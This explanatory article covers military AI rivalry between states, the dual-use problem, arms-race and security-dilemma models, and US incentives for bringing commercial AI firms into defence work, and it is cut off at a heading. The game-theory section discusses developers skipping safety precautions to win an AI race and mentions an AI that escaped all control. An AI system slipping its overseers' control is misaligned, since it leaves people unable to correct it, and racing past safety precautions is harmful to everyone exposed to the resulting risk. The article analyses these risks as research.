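# Competition among states in military AI and the use of incentives for dual-use technology

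## Military AI and dual-use technology: the background

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from office work and intelligence analysis to targeting and autonomous weapons. The United States, China and a growing number of other states compete to build and deploy it. Most of the technology they want was developed for civilian customers by commercial firms, including chip designers, cloud providers, chatbot makers and builders of small drones. Governments try to get these products into their own forces and to keep rivals from buying them. Politicians and journalists often call the competition an arms race, but researchers dispute the label.

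### What makes a technology dual-use

Dual-use technology, such as AI models, chips, cloud computing and small drones, has both civilian and military uses. Whether a product counts as dual-use helps determine whether a firm needs a licence to sell it abroad. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls* summarises the EU's control list, which includes nuclear materials, electronics, computers, telecommunications, sensors, lasers and aircraft navigation. An exporter also needs a licence for unlisted dual-use goods if the buyer intends them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Whether an ordinary computer needs an export licence can therefore depend on the customer.

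Katja Bego, a researcher at the London think tank Chatham House, finds the term "dual-use" "somewhat ill-defined" and traces it to nuclear debates early in the Cold War. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) places AI applications on a spectrum from largely commercial to primarily military. Cloud services, which rent out the computing power that companies use for websites and payrolls, are at the civilian end. Armed forces use them too. In December 2022, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as suppliers.

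Firms train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, on huge amounts of text to write, summarise and answer questions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported the addition of ChatGPT and Grok, two widely known chatbots, to the Pentagon's internal AI platform.

Software that combines data from many sources into one picture has both civilian and military uses. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, sells such software to manufacturers and hospitals, which use it to track things like stock levels and bed counts. Its Maven Smart System combines satellite images and radar tracks for American commanders. Small drones are harder to classify as civilian or military, because the same camera quadcopter can film a wedding or find a trench. Russian and Ukrainian forces have both flown consumer models in the war in Ukraine.

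Software that lets an attack drone recognise and follow a target is at the military end of the dual-use range. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes one version. An operator marks a target on the video feed, and the drone's onboard software keeps tracking it during the final approach, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Bego sees a possible civilian use even for this software, in drones that monitor remote oil and gas installations.

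A product's place on this line can change with its user. The Pentagon offers Grok to its staff for paperwork. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that US forces had also run a government version of Grok inside the Maven Smart System, which supported strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. A foreign government that sees the Pentagon buying chatbot licences cannot easily tell whether they are for paperwork or for supporting strikes. That uncertainty worsens the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe.

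### What armed forces use AI for

Much of the public detail about military AI comes from American officials, who have an interest in defending their programmes and securing funding. Many of their examples come from the war with Iran, which the United States began in February 2026 under the name Operation Epic Fury.

Office work is the military use of AI with the most users. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its personnel access to commercial chatbots, at first Google's Gemini. A senior official said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Within a day, Graham (2026) reported a higher count in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two figures cannot both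 be right if they define a user the same way, because the users in one week cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal. On either count, more than half the workforce has tried it. Staff have also used the portal to create about 100,000 agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Intelligence analysts have long had more material than they can watch or read. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, initially to have software search hours of drone video for people and vehicles. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. According to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), the system combines satellite imagery, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified intelligence in a single interface. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, then pick out and track possible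 targets.

At the start of the Iran war, US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, received a large number of State Department cables. Its data specialists built a tool that found and summarised the ones relevant to its work, such as those about access to bases or limits on overflight, so staff did not have to search hundreds of pages by hand.

The same specialists worked on logistics and planning. The command had placed them on its operations floor for the first time and ordered them to build a basic working tool for each problem within 24 hours. Ryan Samuelson, its chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that they produced roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks. One tool took about 15 seconds to produce a morning summary for the commander of the past day's movements, including how many ran late. Samuelson said this used to take four or five people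 hours. Some of the prototypes remain in use.

The command has yet to achieve most of its larger ambitions for AI. In DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), its commander, General Randall Reed, described using AI to randomise supply routes, so that an enemy cannot learn them, and to forecast what units will need. He listed scarce data, flawed synthetic data and the need for a lot of computing power as obstacles. He also worried that an adversary could manipulate the algorithms and lead American planners into disastrous decisions.

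Planning can also include rehearsing a whole campaign. In 2024, scientists at a college of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) reported that they had built an AI commander, confined to simulation, to lead troops in large computer war games.

In cyber operations, attackers and defenders use much the same technology. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Congress's audit office, describes attackers who write convincing phishing messages with AI and use teams of AI agents to test malicious code against security products. Defenders use generative AI to search source code for weaknesses and to sift network traffic. A program that finds flaws is a clear example of dual use, since finding a flaw is most of the work of either exploiting or repairing it.

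The US Army is moving towards using AI agents for network defence. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported that a task force Army Cyber Command set up in April 2026 has worked out how to staff an entire network-defence team with agents, each in a narrow role such as network analyst. The agents train in an isolated test environment before they move to the Army's real network. People check their work and retrain them between tasks, and the command loosens the limits on them as they improve. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that no agent had strayed outside those limits.

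US Cyber Command, which directs military cyber operations across the services, wants AI to process large volumes of data and respond to threats faster than human operators can. Its request for this work rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. The effort is scattered, and one official told Matishak that everyone was doing "their own 'home brew' thing". NATO operators also built and deployed AI agents in a November exercise with OpenAI's help, according to Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*.

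The largest claims about military AI concern targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported his remark and another official's count of Maven's users, which rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. Stanley's figure measures the pace of strikes, not how often the software identified a target correctly or how many targets US forces would have struck without it. In Gaza, Israel's forces used a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to propose buildings for attack. People decide whether to strike the targets that such systems suggest.

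An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A weapon that only navigates by itself does not meet this definition. Much of the demand for autonomy comes from jamming, because a drone that loses its radio link or satellite signal must find its own way or crash. Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Russia and Ukraine both fly AI-powered drones, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has cautioned that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027. On 2 December 2026 Russian forces struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026) added in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, and that some designs can also find, select and strike a target with no operator.

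### From state-led to commercial innovation

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft. The Manhattan Project was a state programme from the start. Private contractors built the first stealth aircraft, but the US government paid for the work, kept it secret and was the only customer. Stealth technology is still tightly controlled. EUR-Lex lists it among the few technologies that need a licence even to move between EU member states.

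Private firms lead in AI, and the Pentagon buys from them. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that when the second Trump administration took office, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, on what he called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force's research laboratory and elsewhere. As Harper reported, the department now gives its staff frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available, and plans to extend them to its secret and top-secret networks.

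Civilian markets also supply most of the money. Bego puts the largest US technology companies' 2025 spending on data centres, computing and other infrastructure at over $300 billion. That year the Pentagon signed contracts with four leading AI developers worth up to $800 million in total, less than 0.3 per cent of that sum. These contracts are only one part of military spending on AI, but a fuller count would not close the gap. The military is a small customer for these firms, which design their main products for other buyers.

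Software is also easy to copy. Producing a leading AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but the trained model is a file of numbers that takes only storage space to copy. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish these files for anyone to download. By contrast, a state that steals a bomb design must still enrich the uranium, and one that steals the plans for a stealth aircraft must still learn to manufacture it. Running a copied model does require chips and electricity, which are scarce. Mazol called computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges. According to Harper, secrecy is part of the difficulty, because the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data.

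During the Cold War, technology flowed mostly from military programmes to civilian markets. Silicon Valley grew out of defence contracting, and Bego counts semiconductors, GPS and the internet among the technologies that military contracts produced. In the early 1960s the Minuteman II missile and Apollo space programmes bought most of the integrated circuits that American firms could make, at prices few civilian customers would have paid. Commercial buyers arrived once higher production volumes had brought the price down. AI partly fits this pattern, because DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded university work on AI for decades before there was much of a market for it. But the companies that turned the research into today's models did so with private capital and for civilian customers.

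### A short chronology

- **April 2017:** The Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone video.
- **July 2017:** China's government published a national plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- **June 2018:** Google announced, after protests by its employees, that it would not renew its Maven contract.
- **February 2022:** Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, beginning a war in which both sides came to use cheap drones on a vast scale.
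- **October 2022:** The United States imposed its first broad controls on exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- **August 2023:** The Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years.
- **June and July 2025:** The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the developer of Grok.

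## Why rivals react to each other's AI programmes

Two states can drive each other to invest in military AI even if neither wants a war, or even an advantage. Suppose a state buys AI for its air defences because it fears an attack. Its rival sees the chips, data centres and contracts, but not what the software is for. The rival could lose a war if it wrongly assumes the purpose is peaceful, but would only waste money if it wrongly assumes the purpose is hostile, so it plans for the worst and invests too. The first state takes this as proof that its fear was justified and invests again.

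### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this problem in his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma". States have no higher authority to protect them or enforce their promises, and no government can be sure what another intends, let alone what its successor will intend. Jervis argued that two variables determine how severe the dilemma is.

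The severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If taking territory is easier than holding it, a state is safest when it can strike first, and its neighbours know this. If holding is easier, a state can make itself much safer without making others much less safe. The second variable is whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state that only wants to be safe can buy fortifications and show that it has no plans to invade. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, and it nearly disappears when both conditions are reversed.

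Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because the same target-recognition software can guide a missile towards an airfield or an interceptor towards the missile. It is unsettled whether AI favours attack or defence overall. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition, because those wars show which technologies work and help spread them. They think that whether this makes war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence. They judge the direction of these effects but do not estimate their size.

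### Richardson's model

In the 1930s Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, wrote this kind of feedback as a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, measured for instance by annual spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The other letters are constants:

- **k and l** are the reaction strengths: how much the first state adds for each unit its rival has (k), and how much the rival adds in return (l).
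- **a and b** are the drag of cost on the first state and its rival. The more a state already has, the harder it is to pay for more.
- **g and h** are each state's own reasons to arm, such as grievances or ambitions, which would remain even if the other had no weapons at all.

The two levels settle only if ab exceeds kl, meaning that the restraining effect of cost outweighs the states' reactions to each other. For two identical states with a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 2, each one's level stops changing when kx − 0.5x + 2 = 0, which gives x = 2/(0.5 − k).

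| Reaction strength (k = l) | Level at which each state settles |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 20 |
| 0.45 | 40 |
| 0.5 or more | Never settles |

With no reaction, each state would stop at 4 units, so at a reaction strength (k) of 0.3, feedback accounts for 6 of the 10 units. Small changes in k matter more as it approaches 0.5. At 0.5 both states keep adding arms at a steady rate, and above it the build-up accelerates.

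A state that mistakes its rival's civilian AI for military AI behaves as if its k were higher. Suppose each side has one unit of civilian AI for every unit of military AI, and each counts a third of the other's civilian AI as military. Each then reacts to 1⅓ units for every actual unit of military AI, so a k of 0.3 has the same effect as a k of 0.4. Both settle at 20 instead of 10, although neither has become more hostile. If they count two thirds of the civilian AI as military, k is effectively 0.5 and the build-up never stops. Civilian AI is actually far larger than military AI, so misreading even a small share of it could have a big effect.

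This arithmetic assumes that civilian AI grows in step with military AI. If the civilian sector has a fixed size, misreading it adds a constant to g and h and leaves k and l unchanged. Suppose each side has 10 units of civilian AI, a third of it is misread as military, and k is 0.3. Each state's own push to arm then rises from 2 to 3, and both states' military levels settle at 15 instead of 10. A third possibility, probably the closest to the truth for AI, is that the civilian sector keeps growing for commercial reasons. Then g and h keep growing too, and military levels rise with them, even though the states' reactions to each other are weak enough that levels would settle if g and h were constant.

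Richardson knew his model was crude, and described its equations as what people would do if they did not stop to think. States in the model cannot foresee where the spiral leads, negotiate, or give up. The constants never change, even when a government falls or an ally joins in. The model also measures all arms on a single scale. This works passably for battleships but badly for AI, because a better algorithm can matter more than a bigger budget. A state in the model can respond only by changing its own arms level, but a real state can also try to hold down its rival's, as the United States has done by restricting chip exports. Whether spending data show the reactions the model describes is covered later, with the arms race debate.

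### Why some dual-use technology resists arms control

Rivals in an arms race could agree to limit the weapons involved, but each would need to check that the other was complying. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two properties of a technology determine how hard such checking is.

The first property is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outside state can tell military from civilian uses. (Jervis was concerned with telling attack from defence.) It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether firms develop them separately and users deploy them in different places, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to look closely. The second property is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, close inspection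 is dangerous for the state that allows it, because an inspector counting armed drones may also learn how the rest of the air force works or how a company makes its batteries.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period, for 29 cases in all. They sorted the cases into four groups.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with varied checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
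| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right-hand group the "dead zone". Its one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system for verifying compliance.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over different technologies at the same time, with different results. A proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed in the 1960s, when Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets were on well-known launch pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit missiles. In June 1979 they signed another missile agreement, SALT II, while their talks on anti-satellite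 weapons were making no progress. The Soviets kept asking to include the US Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to verify a ban could expose sensitive information about American forces.

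This comparison is persuasive because it holds the rivals and the period roughly constant. The overall count is weaker evidence because the dead zone has only five cases, and for one of them, motor vehicles, Vaynman and Volpe list no attempt at an agreement. They treat that absence as strong support for their theory, but it may just mean that nobody wanted to limit motor vehicles.

AI is not among the 29 cases. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and AI is often used that way. In their conclusion they predict that AI will fall into the dead zone, because the signs of military use are hidden in code and a state that opened the code to inspectors might reveal how many of its other systems work. The reasoning is sound but limited, because it is a forecast from analogy. They suggest that states may do better to restrict how others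 use AI than what AI others possess, although they would then discover violations only after the damage was done.

### Kot on the United States and China

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, yet this alarms Washington much less than China's progress does. The technology's properties cannot explain the difference. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kot, 2025), argues that distinguishability also varies by country. Kot considers it low where the state can give private firms orders, and where civilian and military industries share people, factories and technology. Foreign governments then treat any advanced technology in that country as potentially military. In Kot's version of the dilemma, rivals often react by cutting off supplies instead of building more weapons.

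Kot tests this on US export controls, which he divides into three periods. Under Mao, when the Chinese state ran the economy and geared much of it to defence, the United States imposed a total embargo. Under Mao's successors from Deng Xiaoping to Hu Jintao, private business grew and the United States loosened its controls. It tightened them again after Xi Jinping increased the party's control over firms and promoted military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining its civilian and defence sectors. Kot counted the Chinese organisations on the Entity List, a US register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American technology. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number listed for supporting military uses in China rose from 132 to 712.

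The pattern fits, but much of the detail in the thesis suggests a simpler cause, the degree of hostility between the two governments at the time. The Nixon administration lifted the embargo on non-strategic goods in 1971, seven years before China's market reforms began. In the 1980s the United States also sold China military equipment, including torpedoes, artillery-locating radar and machinery for making shells, because it wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Kot himself calls distinguishability "moot" in those years, yet those years make up a large part of his middle period.

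Kot's own indicators also cause problems. He counts the conversion of defence factories into nominally civilian companies as blurring the line between the military and civilian sectors. China had created more than a thousand such companies by mid-1987, just as Washington was relaxing its rules. Kot replies that perceptions matter more than facts, and that American observers in the 1990s overestimated how far China had liberalised. That may be true, but he infers officials' perceptions partly from the Entity List, which is one of the policies those perceptions are supposed to explain.

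Kot cites research that finds American public and private institutions more deeply intertwined in defence innovation than China's. Yet America's allies have mostly not responded to American firms as Washington has to Chinese ones, which suggests that integration alone is not enough to cause alarm. The Taiwan example also shows that technology alone does not determine fear, but an obvious reason for Washington's calm is that Taiwan is a friend.

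The 1990s offer the strongest support for Kot's argument. US–China relations soured after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 and again during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, so hostility alone would predict tighter controls. But the United States kept loosening them while treating civilian and military buyers differently. From 1996 a civilian customer in China could buy a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without a licence, while the limit for a military customer was 2,000. This is what one would expect if American officials believed they could tell the two kinds of customer apart. However, the loosening may also have had other causes. The allied body that coordinated Western export controls had dissolved in 1994, European firms were ready to fill any order the Americans refused, and US companies were lobbying to sell.

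Kot concedes that hostility might produce both the export controls and the belief that Chinese firms are indistinguishable from the army. To separate the effect of hostility from that of indistinguishability, he proposes comparing periods when hostility was the same but firms were easier or harder to tell apart from the army, though he admits that such periods may not exist. His evidence shows that American officials cite the blurred line between firms and the army when they restrict trade, but not whether they would have restricted it less had the line been clear.

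### Racing to the precipice

States in Richardson's model react mechanically, whereas game theorists model players who take their rivals' choices into account. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used this approach to study a race in which competitors can go faster by skipping safety precautions.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

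Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/n, because the team already had a 1/n chance of winning and its AI would now be more dangerous. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e) rises.

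When μ = 1, dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible lead in capability, and their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and when everyone's capability is public, the leader has to cut corners if the runner-up is close behind. Without this information, teams have neither reason to take risks.

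More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

Several of the model's assumptions fit states poorly. It assumes that one winner takes everything, but armed forces adopt AI piece by piece over many years. Every team is equally hostile to every other, whereas states have allies. The model also treats teams' capabilities as independent, though states copy each other's AI models and buy from the same chipmakers. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model assumes that a disaster hurts all players equally. That might be true of an AI that escaped all control, but a targeting system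 that mistakes friendly troops for the enemy mainly hurts the army that bought it, which gives that army a selfish reason to be careful. The teams also choose only once and cannot respond to what they later see.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop. They suggest in a footnote that the players could also be states, such as the United States and China. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk of disaster outweighs the gain from moving ahead of a rival that has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. If firms find out too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium.

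Knowing a rival's capability can be dangerous, but knowing that it has stopped is useful. However, Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. With low trust, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. For states, the difficulty of telling military from civilian AI would make matters worse, because a government that halted a military AI project inside a busy commercial sector would have trouble proving it.

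Other theorists disagree about whether racing is rational. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with human-level abilities. Its players race no matter how large the catastrophe they would share, because they lose so much by coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a state that holds back may face a slower rival and a lower risk of disaster. It therefore rejects the common view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

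### Arming without feedback

All of this assumes that states arm largely because their rivals do, but they may have other reasons. According to Kot, offensive realists hold that states seek as much power as they can get because nothing else guarantees survival. On this view, China would pursue AI to overtake the United States, and the United States would pursue it to stay ahead, even if each understood the other's programme perfectly. Other scholars focus on domestic actors, such as technology firms and investors who profit from military contracts, or officials who have come to believe that AI is inevitable and fear missing out. Kot considers the evidence for the claim about firms anecdotal so far.

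In Richardson's terms, these explanations have a large g and a k close to zero, and an observer who sees only the level of arms cannot distinguish them from a spiral. Two states with k = 0.3 and g = 2 settle at 10, as do two states with k = 0 and g = 5. The difference appears only if one state in a pair disarms. The other state would then fall from 10 to 4 in the first pair but stay at 10 in the second, where disarming would have gained nothing.

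Governments rarely run that experiment. Growth in both sides' programmes does not show that they are reacting to each other, because both may be responding to the same outside event. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, for example, Chinese technology companies rushed to build their own versions. Two armies' use of the new chatbots would rise in the same way whether they adopted them because they were useful or out of fear of each other.

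## How governments bring commercial firms into military AI

A government that wants military AI usually has to persuade a company to sell it, a step that Richardson's model of arms races leaves out. The company often has better customers elsewhere, so governments offer grants, loans, easier contracts and the prospect of large orders to make military work profitable. Most of the evidence on whether these incentives work is American, because the United States publishes a lot about its own.

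### Why firms stay away

GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) lists three things that make the Pentagon an unattractive customer for firms outside the defence industry: slow contract awards, special accounting rules and the risk to intellectual property.

Delay hurts startups most because one with eighteen months of cash can't wait two years for a decision, as a large defence contractor can. Many defence contracts also require suppliers to record their costs by government rules and open their books to auditors. This is a burden for commercial firms, whose customers rarely ask what a product cost to make. Suppliers also have to meet cybersecurity requirements. The Pentagon set up a certification programme for these in 2020 and simplified it in 2024 after complaints about its complexity, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

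When public money pays for development, the government often gains the right to share technical data with other contractors. This is a serious risk for an AI company whose main asset is an easily copied model.

Employees and the public may object too, as Google learned from the 2018 protests over Project Maven. A company that earns little from the military may decide the revenue is not worth losing engineers over. Some companies have also fallen out with the Pentagon over how it may use their products.

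In the thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract law and buying practices. Firms interested in defence work may have been more willing to answer a military lawyer's questions, and Bowne finished the thesis in February 2023, before most of the chatbot boom.

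Even a firm that wins a contract may get stuck between a prototype and a large order, a gap the industry calls the "valley of death". A research office can pay for a prototype from its own budget, but a large order needs a military service willing to run the programme and a place in a budget that the Pentagon starts drafting about two years ahead. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, noted in a memo on its 2022 results that investors judge how serious the Pentagon is by its production contracts. A one-time grant does little to convince them, because it brings no recurring revenue.

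### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a software company would have to spend $1 million to prepare a bid for a military contract. It has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and the contract would bring a profit of $6 million before the cost of the bid. Bidding would lose the company $0.4 million on average (0.1 × $6 million − $1 million = −$0.4 million), so it does not bid.

If the government pays half the cost of bidding and runs a process that doubles the company's chance of winning, the expected result becomes 0.2 × 6 − 0.5 = +$0.7 million, and the company bids. Either change alone would have been enough, since the grant gives +$0.1 million and the better odds give +$0.2 million.

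Delay can undo most of this expected gain. If the $6 million profit arrives four years after the bid and the company's investors want a return of 20 per cent a year, it is worth about $2.9 million at the time of the bid. The expected gain then falls from $700,000 to about $80,000, even with the grant and the better odds.

A government also cannot double every bidder's chance of winning unless it awards more contracts or has fewer bidders. But it can reject weak proposals before the companies have spent much on them. The cost of grants also adds up. If each bidder has a 20 per cent chance of winning, there are five bidders for every contract, and the government spends $2.5 million on grants to get one supplier.

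### Small-business research grants

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) is one of the few ways for a new firm to start selling to the Pentagon. Federal agencies with outside research budgets of at least $100 million must set aside 3.2 per cent of that money for small businesses. A firm first gets a small award to show that an idea is feasible and can then apply for a larger one to build a prototype. The programme's legal authority lapsed for six months until President Trump signed a renewal on 13 April 2026 that runs until 30 September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

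Some firms, known as "SBIR mills", rely on these awards for income and show little interest in selling a product. From fiscal 2027, agencies must limit how many proposals each firm can submit. The new law also allows awards of up to $30 million to help firms move past the prototype stage. Firms must match the award dollar for dollar with private capital or other federal money. For Pentagon awards, a senior official must also commit to including the technology in the department's spending plans.

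Some of the best causal evidence on these incentives comes from the Air Force's SBIR competitions. Its conventional competitions asked for something specific, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

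Winners and losers normally differ in quality, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to avoid this problem. Three evaluators scored each application independently, and the Air Force funded the applications with the highest total scores until the money ran out. Firms just above and just below that cutoff were about equally good, so any later difference between them probably came from the award. The table gives the effect of winning a first-stage award on a firm's chance of each outcome by January 2023.

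| Later outcome | Open award | Conventional award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | No clear effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | Negative, weak evidence |
| Further SBIR awards | No clear effect | Positive, weak evidence |

Open awards did better than conventional ones, even though they were worth about $50,000 compared with $150,000. Howell and colleagues think open awards work by letting firms show the military a use for technology it did not know about, which also signals to venture investors that a large customer is interested.

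Another possible explanation is that open competitions attracted better firms. Their applicants were more likely to be in places like Silicon Valley, and 9.7 per cent already had venture capital, compared with 2.3 per cent of conventional applicants. To check this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one. Among these firms, an open award still raised the chance of a later Pentagon contract by 15.1 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was no longer statistically significant after controlling for firm age, size and technology. The type of applicant may therefore explain the venture capital result, but it does not seem to explain the result for military contracts.

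The estimates have wide margins of error. A later contract counted even if it was for a different technology, and winning one does not show that the product worked. Rathje was employed by the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid government employee for the research. The sample covers all kinds of technology, not just AI. Still, the same evaluation process and nearby cutoffs make this much stronger evidence than a list of success stories.

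The best-known success story is Anduril, a maker of military drones and software, whose first US government contract was an open SBIR award in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in contracts. But Anduril was founded in 2017 to sell to the military and already had venture capital, so it might well have won those contracts without the SBIR award.

### Flexible contracts

An "other transaction" is a contract that the Pentagon can write without following the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules. The two sides negotiate the terms from scratch, including who owns the intellectual property. If a firm wins a competition to build a prototype and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order it in quantity without another competition. GAO reports that spending through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion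 in fiscal 2024. In March 2025, the defence secretary made them the default for programmes on the Pentagon's software acquisition track.

The main weakness of prototype contracts exempt from the usual rules is that officials see less of a contractor's costs and may overpay. Partly for this reason, ten of the 18 weapons programmes that GAO examined had switched, or planned to switch, to standard contracts for later development and production. A startup that accepted a prototype contract to avoid the usual rules may therefore have to follow them once it receives a large order.

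It is also unclear how much of the money reaches new firms. About 94 per cent of it went to agreements in which at least one nontraditional vendor, meaning a supplier from outside the established defence industry, played a significant part, possibly as a subcontractor. The Pentagon does not know how much these vendors received or how many prototypes led to production. It listed 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of these agreements, but GAO found that only seven of them were standard production contracts.

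Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which exempts nontraditional vendors by default from important purchasing and cost-accounting requirements. Previously, the label rarely changed how the government treated a firm, according to *When nontraditional becomes strategic* by the accounting firm RSM. Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Expands the Benefits of Being a Non-Traditional Defense Contractor* explains that officials could already waive many of these rules, but now have to. A firm of any size legally counts as nontraditional if it has not recently held a contract under the full cost-accounting rules. Microsoft therefore qualifies, while a small supplier that accepts such a contract can lose the status.

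### The Defense Innovation Unit

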